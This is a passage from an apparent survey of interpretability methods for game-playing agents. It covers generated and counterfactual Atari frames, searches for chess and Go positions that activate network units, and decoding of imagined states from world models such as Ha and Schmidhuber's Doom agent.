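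The paper's results for a second Seaquest agent, trained with ACKTR, make this worry more serious. The search for critical frames again produced low oxygen, but the researchers interpreted it as the agent seeing a choice between surviving and suffocating, whereas they had taken it as a sign of ignorance in the first agent. Both interpretations may be correct, since the searches had different targets, but a generator that draws low oxygen too often would also explain both results. A more direct test would be to lower the oxygen meter by hand in a real frame and see whether the Q-value of "up" rises relative to the others.

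Rupprecht and colleagues grant that someone could have found the flaw by going through the 10,000 training frames, but they argue that looking at a handful of samples is much quicker, which seems right. The samples made them suspect the flaw, and they needed only a few rollouts to check.

### When something is missing from the samples

The same paper also drew a conclusion from something missing from the samples, whereas the low-oxygen finding rests on something that appeared too often. The researchers trained a driving agent in a simulator where pedestrians cross only at traffic lights or when no car is coming, and searched for frames in which the agent predicted a low return. The samples contained traffic lights and other cars, but no pedestrian about to be hit, and the researchers concluded that the agent had not learned that hitting people is bad. When they moved the agent to a simulator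 where pedestrians look at their phones and step into the road, it ran them over.

The conclusion was right, but the missing pedestrians alone could not have established it. The generator was trained on frames of the agent driving in a world where pedestrians avoid cars, and those frames may not have included any near-collisions. If they didn't, the generator would probably not produce one even for an agent that brakes for pedestrians. One could test this by training a second agent among distracted pedestrians and using the old generator to search for that agent's low-value frames. If those frames also lack near-collisions, the absence comes from the generator.

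Rupprecht and colleagues show that their generator makes new frames. They compared generated driving frames with the closest training frame, counting a pixel as different if one of its colour values differed by at least 25%. On average, 25% of the pixels were different. But a frame can be new in this sense just because it has familiar cars in unfamiliar places, so this doesn't show that the generator can invent a kind of event that is missing from the training data.

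### Changing a real frame until the agent acts differently

The searches described so far start from a random code. A search can also start from a real frame and look for a small change that makes the agent choose another action. The result, called a counterfactual frame, is meant to help answer a narrower question, such as why the agent moved left and fired in that frame instead of moving right.

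In *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021) built a generator with two inputs. The first is a description of the frame in 16 numbers, produced by an encoder. Another network is trained to predict the agent's action probabilities from this description, while the encoder is trained to make that prediction impossible. The description therefore keeps the scenery and loses whatever correlates with the agent's choice. The second input is the list of action probabilities. The generator learns to redraw the original frame from both inputs, so it has to use the probabilities to fill in what the description lacks.

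To make a counterfactual frame, one keeps the description and changes the probabilities. Simply setting the new action to 100% could give the generator an input unlike any in its training, so Olson and colleagues search for a more plausible list. They compress the 256 activations just before the agent's outputs into a code w₀ of 128 numbers, and then look for a nearby code w that minimises

‖w − w₀‖² + log(1 − p(a′ | w))

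where p(a′ | w) is the probability of the new action a′. The squared distance keeps the change small, and the logarithm falls as the new action becomes more likely. In one Space Invaders example the agent was moving left and shooting. In the counterfactual frame an enemy has gone, and the agent would move right. The less successful examples include a Seaquest frame with two player's submarines, which never occurs in the training data. Small objects such as shots sometimes vanished.

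Olson and colleagues asked 30 people to rate Space Invaders frames from 1 (completely fake) to 6 (completely real). Real frames averaged 4.97, counterfactual frames 4.00, and frames from a stripped-down version of the generator 1.93. The difference between real and counterfactual frames was not statistically significant, but it was almost a whole point, so the ratings are weak evidence that the two look the same.

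In their second study, the researchers asked 60 people which of two Space Invaders agents was faulty. They had masked one agent's input so that it could not see its own ship, but the two agents scored about equally well. Participants first watched a video of each agent and then looked at 20 explained frames. Half saw generated counterfactuals. For the other half, the researchers searched 25 million recorded frames for those in which the agent had acted differently, and chose the one with the most similar activations.

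| Explanation | Found the faulty agent from video | Found it after the explanation | Named the fault afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated counterfactual frames | 57% | 90% | 60% |
| Nearest real frames | 63% | 47% | 17% |

Guessing both answers would give 12.5% in the last column. The real frames matched the game exactly but often differed from the original in many ways at once, so participants could not tell which difference mattered. The task also suited the generated frames unusually well, because the ship never moved in the faulty agent's counterfactual frames and participants only had to notice the one object that stayed in place.

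Neither study measured whether the agent chooses the new action when given the counterfactual frame. *GANterfactual-RL* (Huber, Demmler and colleagues, 2023), which Olson co-authored, did measure this and found that the agent chose the new action in only 17% to 28% of cases, so most of the frames were not counterfactuals. The generator's training had not required the finished frame to change the agent's action.

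Huber and colleagues proposed a simpler method based on image translation, the technique that turns a photograph of a horse into one of a zebra without changing the background. They sort recorded frames by the action the agent chose and train a generator to translate a frame from one group into another. A second network scores how real the result looks and classifies it by action. A further penalty applies when translating the frame back does not recover the original. The generated frames produced the intended action in 46% to 70% of cases, depending on the agent. Removing duplicate training frames and balancing the actions raised the rate for one agent from 45% to 59%.

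The generator makes one frame at a time, while the agents take four as input. Huber and colleagues gave the agent four copies of the generated frame, so the input showed no motion. A useful control would measure how often four copies of an unaltered frame also change the action. *SAFE-RL* (Samadi, Koufos and colleagues, 2024), which concerns automated driving, computes saliency across the agent's past frames and steers the generator's changes towards the regions that seem to influence the agent.

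For their user study, Huber and colleagues trained three Pac-Man agents with different rewards, so that one pursued blue ghosts, one pursued power pills and one avoided ghosts. Participants had to pick the objects that mattered most to each agent, for one point per agent. They averaged 0.8 points without counterfactual frames, 1.18 with frames from Olson's method and 1.65 with frames from the new method. The groups ended up with 30, 28 and 23 people, partly because the researchers excluded anyone who had not looked at the counterfactuals. This rule did not apply to the first group, who saw no counterfactuals, so the other groups may have been left with more careful participants.

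The frames didn't help people choose which agent would score more or survive longer, and people were no more satisfied with them than with no explanation. Several people complained about visual artefacts. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a similar problem with a counterfactual frame meant to show when the agent would move Ms Pac-Man left. Ms Pac-Man is missing from the frame.

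The frames from Olson's method raised the score even though at least seven in ten of them didn't change the agent's action. Each generator had learned from one agent's play, so participants may have learned something from its frames about how that agent usually plays, even when the frames were wrong about what would change its action.

### Realism comes from the generator

Generated frames look much more like the game than anything a pixel search returns, and it's tempting to conclude that they also reveal more about the network. But most of the improvement comes from the generator. In the search used by Rupprecht and colleagues, the network influences the code only through the gradient

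∇ₓT = Jᵀ∇ₛT

Here ∇ₛT is the gradient with respect to the pixels, which a pixel search would follow. J lists how each pixel changes when each number in the code changes. If the network would respond strongly to a pattern of pixels that no change in the code can produce, multiplying by Jᵀ removes that pattern. This removes the noise, but it also hides any real peculiarity of the network that shows up only in patterns that don't look like part of a game frame.

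The made-up coin detector from the discussion of pixel shortcuts adds up the brightness of three pixels and subtracts that of three others. A pixel search finds those six pixels, but a search through a good generator returns a whole coin, with its outline and shading, because a coin is the only thing the generator draws that has the right brightness at those pixels. Someone looking at the picture would naturally think that the unit recognises the shape of a coin. That would correctly predict when the unit responds during play, but the unit responds only to the brightness of the six pixels. The rest of the coin comes from the generator, so a better generator would draw a better coin for the same unit.

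Some published results suggest that the images depend more on the generator than on the agent. Rupprecht and colleagues got reasonable images for Montezuma's Revenge even though the DQN failed to learn a meaningful policy for the game. On Seaquest, their images for the DQN and ACKTR agents were almost identical in quality and interpretability. They took this as evidence that the method works with different training algorithms, but the similarity would also be expected if the generator largely determined how the images looked.

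The network has even less influence on counterfactual frames. When Olson's generator draws a frame, it receives only a short list of action probabilities from the agent. Huber and colleagues' method needs only recorded frames labelled with the agent's actions. Suppose an agent fires whenever its ship is in a certain column, and an alien is usually overhead then. A generator trained on this agent's play could add an alien to turn a "move" frame into a "fire" frame, although aliens don't affect the agent's actions. Feeding the frame back to the agent would expose the mistake if only the alien had changed, but the generator may well move the ship into the firing column too, and then the agent would fire anyway.

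Rupprecht and colleagues report neither of two comparisons that would show how much the network contributes to a picture. One is with random samples drawn from the generator with no target. The other is with pictures made by running the same search, with the same generator, on a network with random weights. Only what differs from both sets of pictures can count as evidence about the trained network.

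### Whole sequences for agents with memory

A single frame can't show everything that matters to an agent with memory. A recurrent network carries a set of activations, its hidden state, from one time step to the next, so its response to a frame also depends on earlier frames. *Understanding RL Vision*, the CoinRun study whose pixel searches failed, used a network without memory to avoid visualising several frames at once.

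Chiswick, Braun and colleagues studied recurrent agents in CoinRun in *Understanding RL agents using generative visualization*, a talk given by co-author Lee Sharkey. They point out that an agent can also use the game as a memory. For example, if it has moved to the right of a wall, its position on the next screen records that move. Tracing the cause of an action back through time therefore requires gradients that pass through the game as well as the agent, and ordinary game software doesn't provide them.

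Chiswick and colleagues use a VAE whose decoder contains the agent. A recurrent network learns to simulate the game, and the agent, with its weights fixed, plays inside the simulation. The simulator draws a frame, the agent chooses an action, and the simulator uses that action to draw the next frame. Every step is differentiable, so they can use gradients to search the VAE's latent space for a whole episode with a given property. They searched for sequences with high or low value, sequences in which the value rises or falls from the first half to the second, particular series of actions, and sequences that strongly activate one unit of the hidden state.

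*Saliency as causality*, a write-up of this approach labelled an unfinished draft, describes a test of whether the simulator had learned the game and not just the agent's habits. The researchers replaced the trained agent with an untrained one, and then with a program that always jumps to the right. The simulated game stayed roughly realistic. Most individual hidden units were hard to interpret, even when the researchers looked at whole sequences. Directions found by principal component analysis, which picks out the combinations of activations that vary most, seemed more meaningful, but the draft has a placeholder where the explanation of what they represent should be.

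The draft's most interesting claim comes from an experiment that changed the agent's hidden state. In CoinRun, boxes are safe to land on and buzzsaws are deadly. Whenever the hidden state moved in the "buzzsaw" direction, the researchers moved it in the "box" direction instead, and the agent reportedly jumped onto buzzsaws much more often. Because this experiment intervenes on the network, it could provide evidence that the agent uses these concepts, which pictures alone cannot. However, the draft gives no numbers, only a note that statistics are still to come, so readers can't judge how large or reliable the effect was.

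The researchers turned off CoinRun's background images, which made the simulator's task easier, but its samples still contained errors, such as play continuing after the agent had reached the coin. They thought a simulator of that size could not handle CaveFlyer, a game with more complicated dynamics. The generated sequences also include only the agent's most likely action at each step, so they leave out anything it does only occasionally.

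For Atari games, a search may not need a learned simulator. *A Differentiable Atari VCS* (2026) presents a differentiable version of the console as a test case for explanation methods, one whose workings are fully known. If gradients pass cleanly through it, a search could produce sequences that the actual game rules allow, without the errors of a learned simulator.

### Diffusion models and imagined episodes

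Most counterfactual frames come from VAEs and adversarial networks, but diffusion models, which start from noise and remove it in many small steps, have largely replaced both for making realistic images. *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders* (2026) is one of several works that use diffusion models to make counterfactual pictures for image models. Diffusion models have been slower to reach game-playing agents. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026) says that counterfactual methods in reinforcement learning have been applied only in simple settings such as Gridworld and Atari, though Samadi and colleagues' work on driving is at least a partial exception.

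*Look Back* (2026) trains a diffusion model on Chrome Dino, a browser game in which a dinosaur jumps over obstacles. The model takes a recorded moment and generates what would have happened if the player had acted differently, while keeping the original random events. Olson and colleagues worked in the opposite direction, looking for a change in the frame that would lead to another action. *Look Back* aims to train better policies, but its model could perhaps also help explain an existing agent by showing what the agent avoided when it jumped.

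Generators are also used to search for failures. *Exploring Critical Testing Scenarios for Decision-Making Policies* (2024) describes an earlier system, GMT, that trains a diffusion model to produce varied test cases in which a policy fails, and keeps adjusting the model during testing. In *DreamTest*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) use a recurrent model to test agents in simulated parking, driving and humanoid walking. They train the model on the agent's training log. Given a starting configuration, such as the shape of a road, the model generates several episodes and estimates how likely the agent is to fail. They then run the most promising configurations in the real simulator. With the same number of simulator runs, the best version of DreamTest found 29% more new failures than the strongest earlier method in parking, 22% more with the humanoid and 79% more in driving.

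This model, too, contains a learned copy of the agent's behaviour, and the search never runs the agent itself. The copy can be out of date because the log also covers earlier stages of training. When Xu and colleagues reran 4,547 of the logged parking episodes with the final agent, 91 had a different outcome, and in 71 of those the agent passed where the log recorded a failure. Such errors matter less here than in a picture meant for interpretation. *DreamTest* returns a configuration that the simulator can run, so checking a false alarm takes one simulator run. A frame from Rupprecht's generator may not correspond to any state of the game, in which case it can't be checked by running the game.

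## Generating chess and Go positions

A program can check in a fraction of a second whether a chess position obeys the rules, whereas people may be unable to tell whether a generated Atari frame matches any state of the game. Getting a search to produce a legal chess position is harder, because activation maximisation improves its input in small steps and chess positions are discrete.

### Why a board is harder than a screen

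An Atari screen with one grey pixel made slightly brighter can still look like something the game might show. But the input planes that encode chess pieces contain only 0s and 1s. If a search over inputs raises the entry for a white queen on d4 from 0 to 0.03, the new value has no meaning under the rules of chess, and the network never received such an input in training.

The twelve entries for a square also depend on one another, because a square holds one piece or none. The gradient doesn't include this constraint, so if a queen on d4 and a rook on d4 would each increase the target's activation, the search raises both entries. Other rules connect squares that are far apart. Each side has exactly one king, and the player who has just moved cannot be in check. Pawns also never stand on the first or last rank.

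In Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine modelled on AlphaZero, 100 of the 112 input planes record something other than the current pieces, as *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) describes. A search that can change all 112 may give White the right to castle with the king on e5, or produce a history in which pieces appear from nowhere. It is safer to search over only the 12 planes for the current pieces and fill in the others by rule. Castling rights can be set to off, but the history is harder to fill in. One could copy the generated position into every earlier slot, much as Huber and colleagues gave their Pac-Man agents four copies of one frame, although in a real game the position changes with every move.

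The regularisers that help with screens don't work well for board positions. Total variation would penalise a lone king on an empty board as if it were speckle. Jitter favours patterns that work anywhere on the board, but moving a pawn from the sixth rank to the seventh puts it one move from becoming a queen.

### One square, two pieces

A toy example shows the two ways in which a search can go wrong. Suppose a square can hold a queen, a rook or nothing, and describe it by three numbers between 0 and 1: q for the queen, r for the rook and e for empty. On a real board one of them is 1 and the others are 0. (Chess networks usually have no plane for empty squares, but the extra number makes the example easier to follow.)

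Take a unit that computes ReLU(q + r − 1), where ReLU is the standard operation that replaces negative numbers with 0. A queen gives 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, a rook also gives 0, and an empty square gives −1, which becomes 0. The unit is therefore never active in a real game. Now let a search change q and r freely, starting from 0.6 each. The activation is 0.2, the gradient favours raising both numbers, and the search ends at q = r = 1 with an activation of 1. It has put a queen and a rook on the same square. (From a start of 0.4 each, the sum is below 1, the gradient is zero and the search never moves.)

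The obvious fix is to require q + r + e = 1, so that the search can only mix the three possibilities. Then q + r can't exceed 1, and the unit stays at 0, as it should.

The same repair fails for a unit that computes ReLU(1 − |q − r| − e). A network can compute this in two layers, since |q − r| equals ReLU(q − r) + ReLU(r − q). When the three numbers add up to 1, the expression simplifies to twice the smaller of q and r. It is therefore 0 for every real occupant and positive for any mixture containing both pieces, with a maximum of 1 at half a queen and half a rook. Rounding that square to one piece to get a real position drops the activation from 1 to 0.

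| Content of the square | q, r, e | First unit | Second unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queen | 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rook | 0, 1, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Empty | 0, 0, 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Queen and rook together | 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Half queen, half rook | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0 | 1 |

First-layer units don't carry this second risk. Each is a weighted sum followed by a ReLU, which makes it a convex function, and a convex function over such mixtures always reaches its maximum at a corner, where every square holds one whole piece or nothing. That corner can be read directly from the weights, without a search. In *Visualization of a NNUE*, a thread on a computer-chess forum, a programmer plotted the weights of an NNUE, a type of small network that conventional chess engines use to evaluate positions. The plot had 1,024 small boards, one for each unit in the first hidden layer, with each square coloured by the weight that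 a white bishop there would have. Another user remarked that the same could be done for every piece of both colours, but that this still wouldn't produce a chess position. One could get closer by giving each square the piece with the largest positive weight and leaving it empty if no weight is positive. That board would maximise the unit exactly, but it might have too many kings to be a legal position.

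The activation of deeper units can peak between the corners, and training does little to prevent this because the network only receives whole pieces, so its response to half a queen is never directly tested. How often real chess networks have such peaks is unknown, but any single case is easy to check by computing the target's activation before and after rounding, and both values should be reported.

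### Relaxing and rounding

Replacing the yes-or-no choice with a mixture is called continuous relaxation. For a whole chessboard, a researcher gives each square 13 unrestricted scores z, one for each piece type of each colour and one for "empty", and converts them into shares with the softmax function:

pₖ = exp(zₖ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/τ)

The shares are positive and add up to 1 whatever the scores are, so the search can change the scores freely by gradient steps. At the end, each square gets the option with the largest share. *Generating and designing DNA with deep generative models* (2017) uses a closely related version of activation maximisation for DNA, where each position in a sequence holds one of four letters instead of one of 13 options.

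The temperature τ controls how strongly the mixture favours the highest-scoring option. If the scores for queen, rook and empty are 1, 0.5 and 0, then at τ = 1 the shares are about 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19. At τ = 0.1 they are about 0.993, 0.007 and almost nothing, so rounding hardly changes the input. *TorchCraft* (2026), a method for designing proteins, lowers the temperature during its search. If the temperature is lowered too early, the square settles on whichever piece happens to have the highest score at that point.

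The toy example shows that a low temperature isn't always enough. If the queen and the rook have exactly equal scores, their shares are equal at every temperature, and the search keeps them equal because that increases the second unit's activation. Adding randomness breaks the tie. *Interpretable Textual Neuron Representations for NLP* (2018), which searches for words that excite units in language networks, uses the Gumbel-softmax trick, which adds random noise to the logarithms of the shares and applies the softmax again at a low temperature. Picking the largest entry afterwards is the same as drawing a piece at random with the shares as probabilities. On most draws, the toy square would then hold nearly a whole queen or nearly a whole rook, and the unit would stay close to 0, as it should.

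*TorchCraft* can end with a different method, straight-through optimisation. It rounds the input before the network receives it, so only whole choices count towards the score, but it calculates the gradient as if the input were still the unrounded mixture. In the toy example, the score could then never exceed 0. However, because the gradient is calculated for a different input from the one the network received, a step that should raise the activation may lower it.

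Another option is to penalize in-between values, for example by μ times the sum of x(1 − x) over all entries. The penalty is zero for whole pieces and 0.5μ for half a queen and half a rook, so for μ above 2 the mixture scores worse than any real occupant. As with the temperature, it's best to start with a low μ.

Relaxation has a mixed record on text, which poses the same problem. *Fluent dreaming for language models* (2024) reports that attempts with Gumbel-softmax failed on BERT, a widely used language network, and had moderate success on smaller ones. Relaxation may work better on a chess board, because each square has 13 options while each position in a sentence has tens of thousands, but this guess has not been tested.

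### Changing whole pieces

A discrete search starts from some position, tries changing whole pieces rather than fractions of them, measures the real activation each time and keeps the best result. On the toy square, it would try all three occupants, find an activation of 0 for each and correctly conclude that none of them activates the unit.

Each of the 64 squares in a chess position can be changed in 12 ways, which gives 768 possible single-square changes. A network can evaluate all of them quickly. Text has far too many possible word swaps for that, so *Fluent dreaming* extends a method called GCG, which uses the gradient to shortlist promising swaps and then runs the network on them to see which work. In chess, a shortlist becomes useful when the search changes two squares at once, because there are 290,304 ways to do that.

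A search often has to change two squares at once to raise a unit's activation. Suppose a unit responds when a bishop pins a knight to a king. If the board has a king but neither of the other pieces, adding just the bishop or just the knight does nothing, so a search that makes one change at a time and keeps only those that raise the activation will add neither. Starting from real positions helps because their pieces are already arranged sensibly. Running the search many times or sometimes accepting a change that lowers the activation also helps.

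The search can easily enforce legality by rejecting any candidate position that breaks a rule. But this can also rule out intermediate positions that the search needs. If each change affects only one square, moving a king requires first removing it or adding a second one, and both are illegal. Counting moving a piece from one square to another as one change avoids this problem.

A legal position can still be absurd, with five white queens and a black king in the middle of the board. Searches over text also produce unnatural inputs. *ADAPT* (2026), a recent method for finding prompts that excite features of language models, describes the usual output of GCG as gibberish that mixes languages, scripts and punctuation. In ADAPT's tests, stronger penalties for unnatural text led to lower activations across the whole set of features, so the method applies its higher penalties only in later rounds.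 The chess equivalent would be to find a strongly activating position first and then remove the pieces that the activation doesn't need.

### Concept backpropagation

Concept backpropagation, which Hammersborg and Strümke used to produce their edited positions, is the best-documented attempt to generate chess positions from a network's internals. It uses gradients to guide a search over whole pieces.

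Their 6 × 6 chess network learned by playing against itself and comes from *Reinforcement Learning in an Adaptable Chess Environment for Detecting Human-understandable Concepts* (2022), an earlier paper by Hammersborg and Strümke. For a position s, let L(s) be the activations of one layer, and let f(s) be 1 if the concept is present and 0 if not. Hammersborg and Strümke first fit a yes-or-no probe P, choosing the weights w and the constant b that minimise

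‖σ(w·L(s) + b) − f(s)‖² + λ‖w‖₁ + λ|b|

over many positions, where σ squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1 and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The probe and the network then stay fixed while the search looks for an edit s* that minimises

λ₁|P(L(s ⊙ s*)) − o| + λ₂ dist(s, s*)

The symbol ⊙ means "apply the edit to the position", and o is the probe output the researcher wants, such as 1 for "the queen is threatened". The first term is small when the edited position gives that output, and the second is small when the edit is small. λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between the two terms.

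For chess, the edit consists of two binary masks. The mask s⁻ marks pieces to remove and s⁺ marks pieces to add, so the edited position is

s ⊙ s* = (s − s⁻) + s⁺

The search can only remove existing pieces and add pieces to vacant squares, so it can't put a queen and a rook on the same square. Hammersborg and Strümke keep the masks at 0 or 1 by using binarised layers, a technique developed for networks whose weights can only be +1 or −1.

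The distance is

dist(s, s*) = c(s ⊙ s*) + ‖s⁺‖₁ + ‖s⁻‖₁

where the last two terms count the added and removed pieces, and c is a classifier trained to tell legal positions from illegal ones. An ordinary rule checker would be more accurate, but it only answers yes or no. The classifier is a neural network, so it has a gradient and can show the search which changes would make a position look more legal. However, the search may also find an illegal position that the classifier wrongly accepts, so it's worth running a rule checker on the final result.

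An example with invented numbers shows how the terms trade off. Let λ₁ = 10, λ₂ = 1 and o = 1, and suppose the original position is clearly legal (c = 0) and gives a probe output of 0.2. The objective starts at 10 × 0.8 = 8. If adding an enemy bishop that attacks the queen raises the probe output to 0.9, the objective falls to 10 × 0.1 + 1 = 2, including a penalty of 1 for the extra piece. If also removing a distant rook raises the output to 0.95, the objective rises to 10 × 0.05 + 2 = 2.5, so the rook should stay. With these weights, an extra change lowers the objective only if it raises the probe output by more than 0.1 or makes the position look more legal.

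Hammersborg and Strümke show four chess examples, three of which reached the desired output. In one of those three, the edit also removed White's leftmost rook and Black's leftmost knight, which have no apparent connection with the threat. Most of the examples contain irrelevant changes like these. They give no success rate for chess, so readers can't tell how typical the four examples are. They also describe the threatened queen inconsistently, as belonging to the player to move in the text and to the opponent in the caption.

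### Where the irrelevant pieces come from

Hammersborg and Strümke attribute the irrelevant pieces to the discreteness of chess. They argue that valid edits that work are hard to find, so the search stops at one that also makes unnecessary changes. As evidence, they note that the method failed more often on chess than on the other data they tried.

Another of their experiments suggests a second possible explanation. They applied the method to a network trained on Californian housing data, using a probe for the number of bedrooms per occupant. The edits changed bedrooms and occupants, as expected, but some also raised the total number of rooms. In one case, rooms rose by 9.0 and bedrooms by only 1.6 (in rescaled units). These inputs can vary continuously, so discreteness can't be the reason. Hammersborg and Strümke conclude that the network's representation of the ratio is entangled with the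 number of rooms, which is plausible because homes with more bedrooms have more rooms. The same could be true of chess. For example, if threatened queens tend to occur in positions with fewer defenders, the probe may have learned to count defenders, and removing a rook would raise its output.

The more frequent failures in chess are good evidence that discreteness makes the search harder. They are weaker evidence about the extra pieces, which could have both causes. Undoing the extra changes one at a time would easily show the cause in each case, but the paper reports no such test. If putting the rook back leaves the probe output and the legality score unchanged, the search added a needless change. If the probe output drops, it depended on something about the rook.

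The choice of weights could also matter. On pictures of clothing, Hammersborg and Strümke raised the weight λ₂ from 0.1 to 0.75 and then to 5, and got very different results from the same picture. They suggest producing many edits with different weights, which takes little computation. For chess, changes that appear under most weights would deserve more trust than those that appear only once.

### What the probe reads

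Even a perfect edit, which adds one attacker and changes nothing else, would show only what the probe reads from layer L, not whether the network uses that information. The gradient passes through the probe and the layers up to L, but not through the later layers, which turn the activations into a move and an evaluation. The method would therefore produce exactly the same edited positions if those later layers were deleted or their weights were replaced with random numbers.

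In chess, we can check whether the probe has learned the intended concept, because f is a program that can run on the edited position. If the probe output is close to 1 but f finds no attack on the queen, the probe is responding to something that usually accompanies an attack, such as many enemy pieces nearby. If f does find an attack, the probe is correct on this one unusual position.

If the network now moves its queen to safety, that doesn't show that it uses w either. The edit placed a real attacker on the board, and any decent chess network would respond to that, perhaps through activations that the probe ignores. Testing whether the network uses w requires keeping the position fixed and changing the activations along w, as causal studies of chess networks do.

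### Go

In Go, two players place black and white stones on the intersections of a 19 × 19 grid, and a group of stones comes off the board when it has no empty points next to it. Each point is empty, black or white, so relaxation needs three scores per point rather than the 13 per square in chess, and a discrete search has 722 single-point changes to try. Jitter also makes more sense than in chess, because a local shape usually works the same way one row up, except near the edge. The capture rule is the main source of illegal positions, because a search that keeps adding stones will eventually leave a group with no empty neighbours. A discrete search can avoid this by removing captured stones after every addition.

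hakuseki (2021), in *Reverse engineering neural networks*, proposed this kind of relaxation on a Go forum. Each intersection would be a mixture of black, white and empty adding up to 1, drawn as a stone in some shade of grey with some degree of transparency. Discrete optimisation would be the fallback if the pictures made no sense. The thread has one reply and no results.

The proposal also raises a problem with KataGo, one of the strongest open-source Go programs. Its network receives extra inputs that the program calculates from the board, including whether a group can be captured in a ladder, a zigzag chase across the board. A search that changes these inputs independently of the stones could switch on "capturable in a ladder" without placing any stones that form one. hakuseki suggested using an older network without the extra inputs, such as one from the Leela Zero project. A discrete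 search could instead recalculate the extra inputs after every change, which a gradient search can't easily do.

Published work on Go networks has mainly examined which parts of an existing position matter. In *Visualizing and Understanding Policy Networks of Computer Go*, Pang and Ito (2021) used techniques from image recognition to study the intermediate layers of a policy network, which is trained to predict the next move, and to follow what happens in the network during training. They also covered parts of the board and measured how the prediction changed. If hiding a corner makes the predicted move much less likely, the corner was important to the prediction. Pang and Ito (2018) had already described these techniques in a conference paper with the same title. The 2021 version adds Grad-CAM, which uses gradients to weight a layer's channels by their influence on the chosen move, then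 sums them and overlays the result on the board as a heat map.

Covering part of a Go board is less neutral than covering part of a photograph. If covering removes the stones, the network receives a different position, in which nearby groups have more room and may no longer be in danger. A large change in the prediction could then be a sensible response to the new position. *Explaining AlphaGo* (2019) deals with a related difficulty by trying to measure how a stone's effect on the network's output depends on the stones around it.

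### How little has been published

As of October 2026, nobody seems to have published results of activation maximisation on Leela Chess Zero, Leela Zero or KataGo. A small experiment could easily have gone unnoticed in a code repository or forum thread, particularly for KataGo.

Software for activation maximisation is available, so missing tools do not explain the lack of generated positions. *TDHook* (Poupart, 2025) presents an open-source library with more than 25 ready-made methods, including activation maximisation. One demonstration uses Maia-1900, a chess network from a project to build programs that play like humans, but it shows saliency maps for a position with a forced mate in two rather than generated positions. The attacking rook and bishop had a positive influence on the choice of the best move, and the enemy king had a negative one. Poupart grants that such maps have limited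 predictive power. He also develops lczerolens, a toolkit for Leela Chess Zero networks, whose *Features* list includes heat maps and probes but no synthesised positions.

Other studies of chess networks also start from existing positions. *Information based explanation methods for deep learning agents* (2023) trains a model to mark the squares that matter to Leela Chess Zero networks, and tests it on famous games, including one between Kasparov and Deep Blue. The marks covered most of the immediate threats. When the researchers moved a black king to a more unusual square, its estimated importance rose. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) illustrates each feature with the dataset positions that activate it most. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) intervenes on activations.

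McGrath and colleagues produced something closer to a synthesised picture for AlphaZero. They calculated a given activation's covariance with each entry of the input, which measures the extent to which the activation tends to be higher when, say, a white knight stands on f3. They then drew the values for all twelve piece planes on one board. This method needs no search or rounding, but the board is a statistical summary and can mislead in ways that a search would avoid. Kings on g1 often have a rook beside them on f1, so the rook will show up even for an activation that depends only on the king. Covariance with single squares can also miss combinations. A unit that responds to any bishop attacking any queen may not covary strongly with any one square.

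The gap may exist because millions of recorded games make it easy to search for real positions that activate a unit, while the discrete input makes synthesis harder than it is for images. Researchers may also have tried synthesis, got unrealistic positions such as boards full of queens, and not published the results. The CoinRun researchers described their failures in enough detail to suggest an explanation, but there are no comparable reports for full-size chess and Go, so it is unclear whether the method fails on these networks or has hardly been tried.

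## Decoding the game states an agent imagines

An agent with a world model uses the model's predictions of the game to practise or to choose moves. The world model is part of the agent, unlike a generator that an analyst trains separately on recorded frames, so pictures decoded from the model's predictions might reveal what the agent has learned about the game.

### From one frame to an imagined sequence

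The procedure needs three networks. An encoder h turns the current frame o into a hidden state s₀, a list of numbers. A dynamics network g takes a hidden state and an action a and returns the next hidden state. A decoder d turns a hidden state into a picture:

s₀ = h(o), sₖ₊₁ = g(sₖ, aₖ), ôₖ = d(sₖ)

Here k is the number of imagined steps. To see what an agent predicts if it moves left three times, a researcher encodes the current frame, applies g three times with "left" as the action, and decodes s₃. The model receives no real frames after the first, so a mistake in s₁ carries over into every later state. The researcher must also choose a source for the actions, such as the agent's own policy, a recorded game or a person at the keyboard.

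The agent usually learns from and acts on the hidden states alone. In that case, the decoded pictures are for human viewers, and an error in a picture doesn't necessarily affect the agent.

### Training inside an imagined Doom

Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, called such a sequence a "dream" and trained an agent entirely inside one. *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018), the conference version, used the term "generated environment" instead. They tested the agent on Take Cover, a scenario from the shooting game Doom in which monsters across the room throw fireballs at the player. The score is the number of time steps survived, up to 2,100, and an average of more than 750 over 100 games counts as solving the task.

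The training data came from 10,000 games played with random moves. A VAE learned to compress each frame into 64 numbers, and a recurrent network learned to predict the next frame's 64 numbers and whether the player would die. An evolutionary search then adjusted the 1,088 weights of a small controller so that it survived as long as possible in the predicted game. The controller received the 64 numbers and the recurrent network's hidden state, but no pictures.

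The recurrent network predicts several possible outcomes with a probability for each, and the simulation picks one at random. As in the search for chess positions, a low temperature τ favours the most likely outcome. The usual formula raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to 1. If the network predicts a 10% chance that a monster fires at some step, the monster fires about 1.2% of the time at τ = 0.5, about three times in ten billion at τ = 0.1, and about 16% of the time at τ = 1.3.

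Ha and Schmidhuber trained a controller at each of five temperatures and then tested it in the real game.

| Temperature | Average score in the imagined game | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |
| Random moves, for comparison | – | 210 |

At the two lowest temperatures, the controller survived almost the maximum time in the imagined game but did no better than random moves in the real one. Ha and Schmidhuber explain that at a temperature of 0.1, the imagined monsters never fired, whatever the agent did. The agent had nothing to learn because the danger was missing from the start, which isn't quite the same as the agent exploiting an error.

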